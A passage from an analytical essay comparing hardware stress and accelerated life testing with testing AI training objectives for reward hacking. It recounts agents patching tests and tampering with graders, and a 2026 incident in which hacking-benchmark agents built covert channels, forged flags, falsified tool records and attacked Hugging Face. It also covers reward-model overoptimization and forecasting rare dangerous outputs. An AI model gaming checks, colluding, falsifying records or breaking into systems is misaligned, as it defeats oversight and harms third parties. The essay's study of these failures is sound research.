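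The advice about root causes carries over well. The Django patch in Rajan's audit, for instance, works only for the file names in the test. Adding another file name to the test would be like replacing the snapped wire, since the next patch could include that name too. Choosing the names at random for each run would make any list of names useless. A tester could defeat the Astropy patch by renaming the test functions that trigger it, but it would be better to run the submitted code so that it can't see what is calling it. Zeng and colleagues' sealed grader is a repair of this broader kind, since it blocks every exploit that depends on reaching the grading program.

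Nelson's warning applies only partly to AI objectives. Some of the deviations that Rajan counted may be harmless, and a tester who tightens the tests against all of them will waste effort and may start rejecting honest solutions. But a hardware engineer can dismiss a failure at 140 °C because the product will never get that hot, whereas an exploit that only today's strongest model can find, and only when instructed to, may be easy for an ordinary model to find in two years.

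Sandia's warning applies almost unchanged. When a strong model searches a repaired objective for exploits and finds none, the testers have learned something about that model. To draw any conclusions about the next model, they would need to know how the rate of exploits changes with the strength of the optimizer. Rajan's audit has only two data points for this, one for each model he tested.

### Do the rounds of repair come to an end?

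The main objection to treating objectives this way is that a repair may only send the optimizer to the next-best exploit. HALT has the same problem in principle, because removing the weakest point leaves the second weakest in its place, but HALT programmes do finish. *What is HALT?*, an introduction on a website for the method, tells engineers to continue until they can find no weakness that could cause failures in the field, or until the remaining ones are not worth the cost of fixing. Hobbs reports that in 1983 several HALTs on one electromechanical product identified 340 problems, and the maker removed them all before production. He adds that companies with some experience of HALT can design products that go through it with no relevant failures.

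There are good physical reasons for this. A circuit board can fail in many places but in few ways. CALCE lists 22 typical defects that the combined stage exposes in solder joints, plated holes, connectors and a few other places, and attributes all of them to mechanical fatigue or overstress. An engineer who strengthens the joints therefore deals with many possible failures at once. The materials also limit how much the product can be improved. Once the solder melts or the plastic softens, further improvement would require different materials, so the testing stops.

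A hardware repair can create a new fault. Hobbs recalls a product whose designers added cooling fans to prevent heat failures. The fans collected lint and vibrated, the vibration caused more failures, and the designers added still more fans. He told them to go back to one fan and clean it occasionally.

Whether the rounds end for an objective depends on how quickly the remaining exploits become rarer as testers close the most common ones. Suppose an objective has 1,000 exploits and testers always close the most common remaining exploit. In one case, each exploit is half as likely to turn up as the one before it. In the other, the second exploit is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on to the thousandth. The table gives the share of the original exploit probability that is left in each case.

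| Exploits closed | Each half as likely as the one before | The $k$-th is $1/k$ as likely as the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 31% |

In the first case, ten repairs are nearly enough. In the second, an optimizer can offset a hundred repairs by drawing about three times as many samples. A circuit board probably resembles the first case, because a few mechanisms account for most of its failures. The published numbers don't show which case fits objectives. Zeng and colleagues' repair left the success rate at 43% of its original value, but that is only one round. Deciding between the two columns would require the rate after each of several rounds, with the same attacker every time.

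Rajan's three runs with the stronger model show how much a single attacker finds when it repeats a search. Each run cracked 28 or 29 tasks, and together they cracked 35. If those were the only tasks the model could crack, and all were equally easy, each run would find about 81% of them and three runs together would miss fewer than one in a hundred. But a task that the model cracks only one time in twenty would go uncracked in all three runs 86% of the time, so the model may be able to crack more than these 35.

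Changing the attacker undoes much of this progress. The weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, found deviating patches on 11 of the 49 tasks. If a developer had repaired those 11 perfectly and confirmed that Sonnet 4 could find no more, the usual stopping rule would have ended the HALT. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on about 28 tasks per run, so at least 17 tasks, about a third of the total, would still have been open to it.

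The clearest case of an optimizer moving on to another exploit is an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of METR's investigation. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. In June, some agents had found a way to communicate with each other, which the test was supposed to prevent. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and shut the channel down without working out what was going on, which in HALT would be like repairing a failed unit without finding the root cause. In July, the agents found a better channel, and 1,200 of them formed a shared message board.

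The next events on the board are even closer to the objection. The agents worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. Then two of them read the paper that describes ExploitGym and warned the rest that the scorer would check how each flag had been obtained. OpenAI had never implemented that check, but the paper's description of it was enough to push the agents towards a far more damaging exploit. They looked for ways to falsify their own records, then for the scorer's source code, and the search for this code led several hundred of them to attack Hugging Face.

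This is only one incident, and it is unusual because some of the tasks were impossible. An agent facing an impossible task has no honest way to score, so closing one exploit can only lead it to another or to failure. When a task can be solved honestly, repairs can remove the incentive to cheat. In the earlier notation, an objective fails when $e \le c < h$, meaning the agent is strong enough to find the exploit but too weak to solve the task honestly. Each successful repair raises $e$. Once $e$ reaches $h$, any agent able to find the exploit can also do the work, and the objective no longer fails in this way. Testers therefore only have to remove exploits that are easier than honest work. An impossible task has no finite $h$, so the right repair is to delete it.

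This end point is attractive, but it relies on agents doing the work whenever they can. It is also hard to reach on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where $h$ is high and even a difficult exploit may be easier than the honest solution.

### Patching, as in aviation

Some people aren't alarmed by endless rounds of repair because they think safety has always come about this way. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares making AI safe to making aircraft safe. "There is no grand theory of why airplanes crash," he writes. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and other problems are handled the same way as they arise. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for anything unusual, so they can find some problems before a crash. Decker doubts that anyone can do much about a technology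 before it exists.

HALT supports much of this. The farm equipment company needed only a way to provoke its product's faults early, not a theory of them. A tester can't repair an exploit that no optimizer has found and no person has thought of.

Aviation has relied on theory more than Decker allows, though. The cold proof tests of the F-111 could rule out large undetected cracks, but engineers needed fracture mechanics to conclude this. Patching also works for aircraft because repairs stay effective. Gusts do not become better at exposing weak joints, so a joint that engineers strengthened in 1990 is still strong enough. The hypothetical repairs against Sonnet 4 would have lost much of their effectiveness as soon as Sonnet 5.5 arrived.

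Astral Codex Ten replied to Decker with a thought experiment in which slow-witted demons enslave him, beat him for each mistake and escape attempt, and conclude that he will still obey once he is stronger than they are. It argues that punishing an agent whenever it is caught cheating, while rewarding it for high scores on impossible tasks, may teach it to avoid getting caught. This is an objection to patching the agent. HALT engineers change the specimen and leave the load alone. When the test is of an objective, the objective is the specimen and the agent is the load, so the equivalent fix is to close the loophole. Penalizing the model for cheating while leaving the loophole open changes the load and keeps the weak specimen. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that bad habits learned in one kind of training environment do not seem to spread immediately to others, and that AI companies seem committed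 to removing impossible tasks, so that fault may well be fixed.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on monitoring, which Decker counts among the safeguards. Accident investigators can trust a flight recorder because the aircraft cannot edit it, but some agents in the July incident falsified the record of which tools they had used. METR identified 96 such agents, and Astral Codex Ten notes that there could have been more.

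## Accelerated life tests and the models that predict normal life

Engineers run an accelerated life test (ALT) to get the lifetime that a HALT doesn't provide. They use a formula to convert failure times at raised stress into lifetimes at the use condition.

For some products, engineers can predict normal life from a faster test with almost no formula. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If engineers run the machine 16 times a day, the bearing lasts about 10 months, because it gets through its loads 14 times as fast. They assume only that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace, but even that assumption can be false. A toaster that never cools between slices runs hotter than a toaster in a kitchen, and some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

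Cables and satellite components run continuously, so engineers can't shorten a life test by cutting out idle time. Instead, they raise the temperature or voltage, and then they need to know how much faster the product ages to predict its life in normal use.

### Turning hot hours into cool years

The acceleration factor (AF) is how many times faster failure comes at the test stress than at the use condition:

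$$T_{\text{use}} = AF \times T_{\text{test}}.$$

If the acceleration factor is 20 and a tenth of the samples have failed after 500 hours on test, a tenth of the products in service should fail within 10,000 hours. This calculation assumes that stress speeds up failure by the same factor for the weakest sample as for the strongest.

Engineers usually test groups of samples at several raised temperatures. They describe the spread of lifetimes with a distribution, often the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. They then fit a line relating typical lifetime to temperature and extend it down to the temperature of normal use. The usual line comes from Svante Arrhenius, who found in the late 1800s how temperature affects the speed of simple chemical reactions. It gives

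$$AF = \exp\left[E_a\left(\frac{11605}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{11605}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right],$$

where the two $T$s now stand for temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). $E_a$ is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV). For a simple reaction this is the least energy that sets it off. For a real product it is a number that engineers estimate for each failure mechanism, and a higher number means that heat speeds the mechanism up more.

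Escobar and Meeker work through an example of a power element whose parts are glued together. Its designers meant it for use at 50 °C, and the plan was to test it at 120 °C, which makes the bracket in the formula about 6.39. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The last column below is for an illustrative case in which half the samples fail within 1,000 hours at 120 °C.

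| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Predicted median life at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | 2.8 years |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | 5.3 years |

The longest prediction is more than three times the shortest, though the test result is the same in every row. Because the activation energy is in an exponent, each error of 0.1 eV nearly doubles or halves the predicted life. Testing more samples at 120 °C would make the 1,000-hour figure more precise, but engineers need results from at least one other temperature to estimate the activation energy.

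Engineers can also test closer to the use condition. At 80 °C the three acceleration factors would be about 3.4, 4.6 and 6.2, so the longest predicted life would be less than twice the shortest. But with an activation energy of 0.5 eV, the test would take more than five times as long.

R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic." With an activation energy of 0.5 eV, the power element's acceleration factor stays at or below 10 only if the test is no hotter than about 98 °C.

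For voltage, engineers mostly use an inverse power law, $AF = (V_{\text{test}}/V_{\text{use}})^{p}$, which is also sensitive to the value chosen for its exponent. For one generator insulation, designed for 120 volts per millimetre and tested at 170, exponents of 7, 9 and 11 give acceleration factors of about 11, 23 and 46 respectively.

### Little evidence at the temperature that matters

Engineers could check an extrapolation by testing some samples at the use condition, but these samples rarely fail soon enough to be informative. Hooper and Amster tested an electronic component, which Escobar and Meeker call Device-A, to see whether it would meet its reliability target over 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C.

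| Temperature | Failures | Units tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0 | 30 |
| 40 °C | 10 | 100 |
| 60 °C | 9 | 20 |
| 80 °C | 14 | 15 |

The engineers learn very little from the 30 units at 10 °C, none of which failed. If a tenth of such units failed during the test, as happened at 40 °C, a group of 30 would still show no failures about 4% of the time, so the result is consistent with almost any failure rate below 10%. The prediction for 10 °C depends almost entirely on the three hotter groups and the Arrhenius line fitted to them. Escobar and Meeker regard this as normal, since accelerated tests typically provide no useful evidence about model errors near the use condition.

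Engineers trust the line for other reasons, such as chemical theory or long experience with the same failure mechanism. Wayne Nelson writes that when motor insulation does not follow the Arrhenius relationship, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship." This reasoning assumes that the heat only speeds up a failure that would have happened anyway.

A good fit to the test data is weak support for a model's prediction of normal life unless theory or experience also supports the model. For one test of metal springs, Escobar, Meeker and a colleague compared two models of how life depends on compression. The model that used the logarithm of the compression predicted that a tenth of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles, while the one that used the compression itself predicted 84 million. The data favoured the logarithm but could not rule out the alternative. The engineers preferred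 the logarithm because they had seen the same failure in similar materials.

A more flexible model can fit the test data better but predict normal life less accurately. In a test of light-emitting diodes, analysts added a term that let temperature and current reinforce each other, because it improved the fit at the harshest conditions. The resulting model predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in normal use than they had in the test. Escobar and Meeker conclude that simple models with the right shape are generally more useful than elaborate ones.

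### A load curve for a learned objective

For an AI objective, the equivalent of a life-stress model would be a formula that predicts the quality of the resulting work from the optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues produced the best-known formulas of this kind in 2022, using GPT-3-generation language models.

Their objective was a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring true quality would have taken many human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the answers with the gold model. As in Countdown-Code, this let them measure the intended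 goal exactly.

Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall of the gold score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For keeping the best of $n$ samples, and for reinforcement learning (RL), they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ in the sampling formula and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ in the RL formula. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so the researchers do not expect it to hold for very small $d$.

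The coefficients played the role of the activation energy. As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size, so larger reward models withstood more pressure. For RL, $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same at every size. A developer could therefore measure a few small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but the coefficients followed no clean rule as the amount of data increased.

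Gao and colleagues tested the sampling formula more strictly than most accelerated life tests allow. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then drew up to 60,000 and found that it still held. They extrapolated from mild to harsh conditions, the reverse of an accelerated life test, but only over a short range of $d$, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. One prompt in the study is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge." With 100, its top answer was about tornadoes, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, its top answer was a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, but most people would not, so the "true" quality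 in this experiment is only an approximation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

Gao and colleagues partly explain the shape. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise, harder selection would partly favor answers with lucky noise. If the noise varied as much as the quality and both followed bell curves, half of every gain in score would be a gain in quality. Quality would still keep rising, but in the experiment it fell. They think that the optimized answers had moved outside the range on which the reward model had learned. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

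This explains why a curve might turn down, but not why it should follow these particular formulas, which the researchers chose after trying several. Escobar and Meeker would call these empirical models, which can fit the available data well and still give nonsensical predictions outside its range. Gao and colleagues advise caution because more capable systems may begin to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

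### How far the curve can be extended

Suppose a reward model follows the sampling formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.10$, round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Quality then peaks at $d = 5$, or at about $d = 4.2$ if $\beta$ is really 0.12. The last column of the table uses the RL formula, with coefficients (0.9 and about 0.18) that make it match the first curve at $d = 1$ and $d = 3$.

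| $d$ | Sampling formula, $\beta = 0.10$ | Sampling formula, $\beta = 0.12$ | RL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.92 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 4.17 |

Up to $d = 3$, close to the limit of the sampling experiments, the three curves differ by less than 10%, so ordinary measurement error could hide much of the difference. At $d = 8$, the highest prediction is 13 times the lowest.

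A mistake about $\beta$ does limited harm near the peak, where the curve is flat. A developer who stops at $d = 5$ when the peak is really at 4.2 loses only about 4% of the best achievable quality. But these two values of $d$ correspond to about 200 billion and 94 million samples, so a developer who sets the limit as a number of samples would set it about 2,000 times too high.

Using the wrong formula does far more harm. The RL curve in the last column doesn't peak until $d$ is about 52. As with the spring, two formulas that fit the same data give failure points that differ by a factor of ten.

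Researchers have faced this choice between formulas in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, also over-optimize. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the RL formula fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the sampling formula, fitted about as well.

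### What later work confirmed and changed

Later work supports the rise and fall itself. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for some sampling methods, including best-of-$n$, more pressure always helps, always hurts, or changes the direction of its effect exactly once. The paper calls the turning point after which quality falls the hacking threshold. Under the conditions of the proof, a developer who finds this threshold can rule out a second peak at higher pressure. The theorem doesn't give the threshold's location, which is the quantity an engineer would want from an ALT.

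*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents the curves as empirical support for the view that reward hacking is a structural instability of training on proxies. This view seems somewhat stronger than the evidence. The curves do show quality falling under enough pressure, but $\beta$ also shrinks as reward models grow, so reaching the peak may take more pressure with larger reward models.

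The largest change concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had no clean rule. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Before fitting any curves, they derived a limit on how much quality can improve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

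where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit has two parts, one set by the budget and one by the data. An optimizer that may move only $K$ units from its starting point can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations on average. The data contain $M$ comparisons, which involve at most $2M$ different answers, and only about $2pM$ of those are relevant. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of the relevant answers is on average at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean.

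A developer can use this to choose a budget in advance. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. If 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt ($p = 0.01$), then $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons would support a budget of roughly 8 units, about as much as keeping the best of 8,000 samples uses. This is only a rough guide because nobody knows $p$ for a real task.

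The experiments fitted the theory well. The best quality achieved with the smallest reward model followed the square root of $\log M$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. The result also held when about a third of the comparisons had the wrong label.

However, $\log M$ without the square root reached 0.990 for the same model, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the theory's formula. The tests clearly distinguished the two formulas only for the larger reward models. The choice matters less for this extrapolation than it did for the peak. If both curves pass through the results for 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further thousandfold increase in data adds about 0.85 times the original improvement under the theory's formula and 1.1 times under $\log M$.

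The new theory sets a ceiling on quality but doesn't describe how quickly quality falls once the optimizer goes too far, so it doesn't replace the 2022 curves. Aouad and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with an idealized calculation that reweights existing answers, and left tests with real training runs and human judgements to future work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

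The over-optimization curves concern heavier loads, but an objective can also fail because the same model pursues it many more times, much as the washing-machine bearing wears out after enough ordinary loads. In the earlier sampling example, 60,000 clean outputs ruled out exploits more common than one in 20,000 but did not show whether a rarer one would appear in a million runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting such rare failures from a small test.

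A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still comply once in ten thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability, $p$. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest $p$, so they try to predict the highest $p$ that will occur in deployment.

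For this they use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest or smallest of many random numbers. Reliability engineers already rely on it. A large system with many similar weak points fails when the first of them does, and this is one justification for the Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that for high scores

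$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the share of queries that matters in deployment, such as one in 100,000.

If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log p$ for the worst expected query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a hundred elicits the behaviour with probability $10^{-8}$, and the worst in a thousand with probability $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so it should be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400. A test of a thousand queries with one answer each would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

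Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of up to 90,000 queries, or more for some measures. Most of the tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The team compared its method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries in the test. In the table, a log error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

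| Measurement | Fit to the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Log error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low, worst query | 34% | 72% |
| Log error, share of queries above a risk threshold, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Log error, chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

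Forecasts for the worst query fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers predicted 90,000 queries from 900. That is good for an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude, but the other forecasts could be badly wrong. An average log error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, so if 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average.

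The bell curve's predictions got worse with more data. The curve describes most of the queries, and measuring those more accurately doesn't help if the tail has a different shape. An engineer with the wrong life-stress formula would have the same problem, because more samples at 120 °C would only make a wrong prediction for 50 °C look more precise.

A tester could apply the method to an objective by giving one agent many tasks and estimating the chance of an exploit on each. Exploits take many forms, though, so the tester would probably have to run each task repeatedly and check the results. Jones and colleagues did something similar when they looked for any useful dangerous instructions rather than one fixed sentence. They drew 100 answers per query, or 500 when too few queries had produced such instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed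 more than half the time. This would be very expensive with an agent that takes hours on each task.

The forecast also applies only to more queries of the same kind, sent to the same model. Jones and colleagues assumed that people asking for dangerous information did not adapt to the model's answers, and did not study changes in the mix of queries between test and deployment.

Later work has concentrated on the estimates themselves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated the risk of each query in a 30% sample of 7,725 queries and reliably predicted the worst risk among the rest. But the extrapolation was short, since the rest were only a little over twice as numerous as the sample.

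Methods that search for rare triggers can give misleading estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one common method often finds no triggering input for the rarest behaviours and then estimates their probability as zero. Another tends to overestimate rare events, which can lead auditors to investigate false alarms.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and trains the agent to make the forecast more accurate. The researchers split each set of training tasks into a small group for fitting and a large group that simulates deployment, and train the agent so that the small group predicts the worst result in the large one. This is like making the load on a part more regular to better predict when the part will break. It helps only if the agents that later pursue the objective have had the same training.

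## When the harsh test produces a different failure

A hen's egg hatches after three weeks at about 38 °C. At 100 °C it cooks within ten minutes, but no acceleration factor can convert the cooking time into a hatching time, because cooking and hatching are different processes.

Every accelerated test rests on one condition: the failure mechanism that ends a product's life in the test must be the one that would end it in normal use. Escobar and Meeker put this first among their guidelines. To state it exactly, suppose that a product could fail in several ways, and that mechanism $i$ acting alone would end its life after a time $T_i(s)$ at stress $s$. The product fails as soon as the fastest mechanism breaks it:

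$$T(s) = \min_i T_i(s).$$

An engineer predicts $T$ in normal use by measuring it at the test stress and multiplying by the acceleration factor of the mechanism that broke the samples. The prediction is right only if that mechanism is also the fastest in normal use. Heat speeds up some mechanisms far more than others, so the fastest one in the oven may not be the fastest in a customer's house.

### Failures that only the test causes

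Escobar and Meeker describe a test in which engineers ran light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at six temperatures and two currents to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. The engineers counted a diode as failed once it had lost 40% of its original light. None became that dim during the test, so they extended each diode's dimming curve to the point where it would. But the diodes at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, had developed a new kind of failure. Including them gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so the engineers left those diodes out of the final model.

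Something similar happened when engineers tested plastic insulation for powerful electromagnets at five electric stresses between about 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to predict its life at 50. On logarithmic scales, the lifetimes at the four lower stresses fell roughly on a straight line, but those at the highest did not. Insulation engineers thought that heat had probably built up in the material at that stress, an effect that was not important at the lower stresses.

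A failure that only the test causes can make a product seem to last longer than it would in normal use. Suppose that life falls with the fifth power of the stress, and that samples last 1,000 hours at twice the normal stress. At four times the normal stress they should last about 31 hours, but a new mechanism breaks them after 10. An engineer who draws a line through both results will conclude that each doubling of the stress divides life by 100, and will predict 100,000 hours of normal use instead of the true 32,000.

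Engineers who drop results from their harshest tests need a reason besides a poor fit to the trend line, such as a new kind of damage in the failed samples. Otherwise they could discard any result that didn't fit.

### Failures that the test hides

A mechanism that is fast in the test can also hide a slower one that matters in normal use. Suppose a part can fail through mechanism A, with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, or mechanism B, with 0.3 eV. At 120 °C, A breaks the part after 1,000 hours, and B would have broken it after 3,000. The Arrhenius formula gives the lifetimes at other temperatures.

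| Temperature | Life if only A acted (hours) | Life if only B acted (hours) | What breaks the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 °C | 240 | 1,950 | A |
| 120 °C | 1,000 | 3,000 | A |
| 100 °C | 4,900 | 4,800 | Either |
| 80 °C | 28,300 | 8,200 | B |
| 50 °C | 598,000 | 20,400 | B |

An engineer who tests at 120 and 140 °C sees only failures through A. The results lie exactly on an Arrhenius line, which predicts a life of 68 years at 50 °C. In normal use the part fails through B after two years and four months, so the prediction is nearly thirty times too long. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* notes that engineers who claim a reliability from such tests assume that one failure mechanism dominates and that they have identified it. Here the engineer has correctly identified A as dominant at 120 °C, but B dominates at 50 °C.

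Real samples vary, so a careful engineer might notice B. If the lifetimes for each mechanism follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale, B will cause about 6% of the failures at 120 °C, and a test of 20 samples will have about a 71% chance of including at least one of them. But the engineer will only find out by opening the failed samples, and could easily blame one odd sample on a manufacturing fault. To measure B properly, the engineer must test below 100 °C, and at 80 °C that takes about 11 months instead of six weeks.

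In the 1980s General Electric tested a new rotary compressor for its refrigerators. According to a 1990 Wall Street Journal account, it ran about 600 of them non-stop for two months at raised temperature and pressure, which was meant to represent five years of use. None failed. Technicians who took units apart found discoloured motor windings, worn bearing surfaces and signs that the oil was breaking down, but their supervisors discounted these findings. The compressors began to fail in customers' homes in 1987, and the company replaced more than a million of them and took a $450 million charge.

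The LED engineers had no failures either, but they measured how much each diode had dimmed and could predict when it would fail. General Electric's count of zero failures out of 600 left out the wear the technicians had seen.

Exploits can hide each other too. An agent that can rewrite the test file has little reason to try anything subtler, so a tester who sees it do this every time learns nothing about the other loopholes. But the tester can make the file read-only and run the agent again, whereas hardware engineers usually can't switch off a chemical reaction to see what would fail next. When Zeng and colleagues sealed off the grading program, the attempts that still succeeded must have used other routes, and the easier route may have hidden some of them before.

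For an objective, the equivalent of a worn bearing is an exploit an agent tried and failed to complete, or a hole it used for something harmless. A tester who records only final scores will miss both. The communication channel that OpenAI closed in June 2026 without investigating was one such sign.

### Exploits that appear once agents are strong enough

Just as a physical part fails through its fastest mechanism, an optimizer tends towards whichever behaviour scores highest. As the optimizer becomes more capable, its score from honest work may rise slightly, while its score from an exploit it could not previously carry out may rise much more. At some level of ability the exploit scores higher and the optimizer switches to it, much like the change from B to A near 100 °C. A developer who has tested only weaker optimizers will have seen no exploits, even if the test results follow a smooth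 curve.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported sudden drops in true reward caused by switches of this kind. They trained agents with flawed objectives in four simulated environments, and varied the agents' abilities by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. In some cases an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once its ability passed a threshold, which they called a phase transition.

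In one environment, an AI system controlled a car that was merging onto a highway. The objective was the average speed of all cars, while the intended goal was a short average commute. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slowed down the more numerous cars on the highway. In a hypothetical example with ten cars, if the car merges and all ten drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays on the ramp and the other nine drive at 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

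Engineers could leave out the diodes tested at 130 °C because nobody would use them at that temperature. AI developers, however, want to predict what happens under optimizers stronger than those they tested, which is where a new mechanism would appear. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt suggested comparing new agents with a trusted one to detect abnormal behaviour, rather than proposing a better curve.

Their agents were small and specialized, and later work with language models does not always show a sudden change. Gao and colleagues, for example, found smooth curves of quality against optimization pressure. But their models had no files to alter and no grading program to search for, so the curves cover only one kind of exploit, writing answers that the reward model overrated. Curves fitted to models too weak to break into a computer could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

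Rajan's audit covers only two models, which is too few to distinguish a jump from a steady climb. Its totals also don't show whether the stronger model used the same tricks more often or found new ones. A tester could find out by counting the exploits separately by mechanism, as an engineer sorts broken samples by cause. Writing the Astropy patch, for example, requires knowing how code can find out which function called it, so a model without that knowledge would never produce such a patch, however many times a tester sampled it.

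Whether the overall rate jumps also depends on how many tasks share a loophole. If each task has its own loophole and each takes a different level of skill to find, an improving model finds them one at a time, so the overall rate can rise gradually even if every task fails abruptly. If all the tasks use a grading program that the agent can reach, a model that learns to alter it can cheat on all of them at once.

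Exploits can also seem to appear suddenly because testers count only complete ones. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and an agent has the same chance of completing each one. At 50% per step, it completes the exploit about once in a thousand attempts. The success rate rises to about 3% at 70% per step, 35% at 90%, and 74% at 97%. The exploit goes from rare to common between 70% and 90%, even though the agent's skill at each step improves steadily. A tester who scored the individual steps could predict this, much as the LED engineers used the dimming, but only for exploits the tester had already thought of.

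### How an overload made the Comet's test section last longer

Some tests produce the right failure mechanism but change the specimen, so that the failure comes later than it would in normal use. The standard example is the de Havilland Comet, which became the first jet aircraft in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. At altitude, its cabin pressure was 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, and de Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice that difference. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company believed a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the regulator's experts agreed.

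This already meant predicting fatigue from a test of bursting, a different mechanism. By 1953 engineers had begun to doubt the assumption, and de Havilland ran a fatigue test on the front test section. The company had previously raised the section to between one and two times the working pressure about 30 times, and to just over the working pressure another 2,000 times. The section survived about 16,000 more cycles, 18,000 in all, before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company was aiming for a life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

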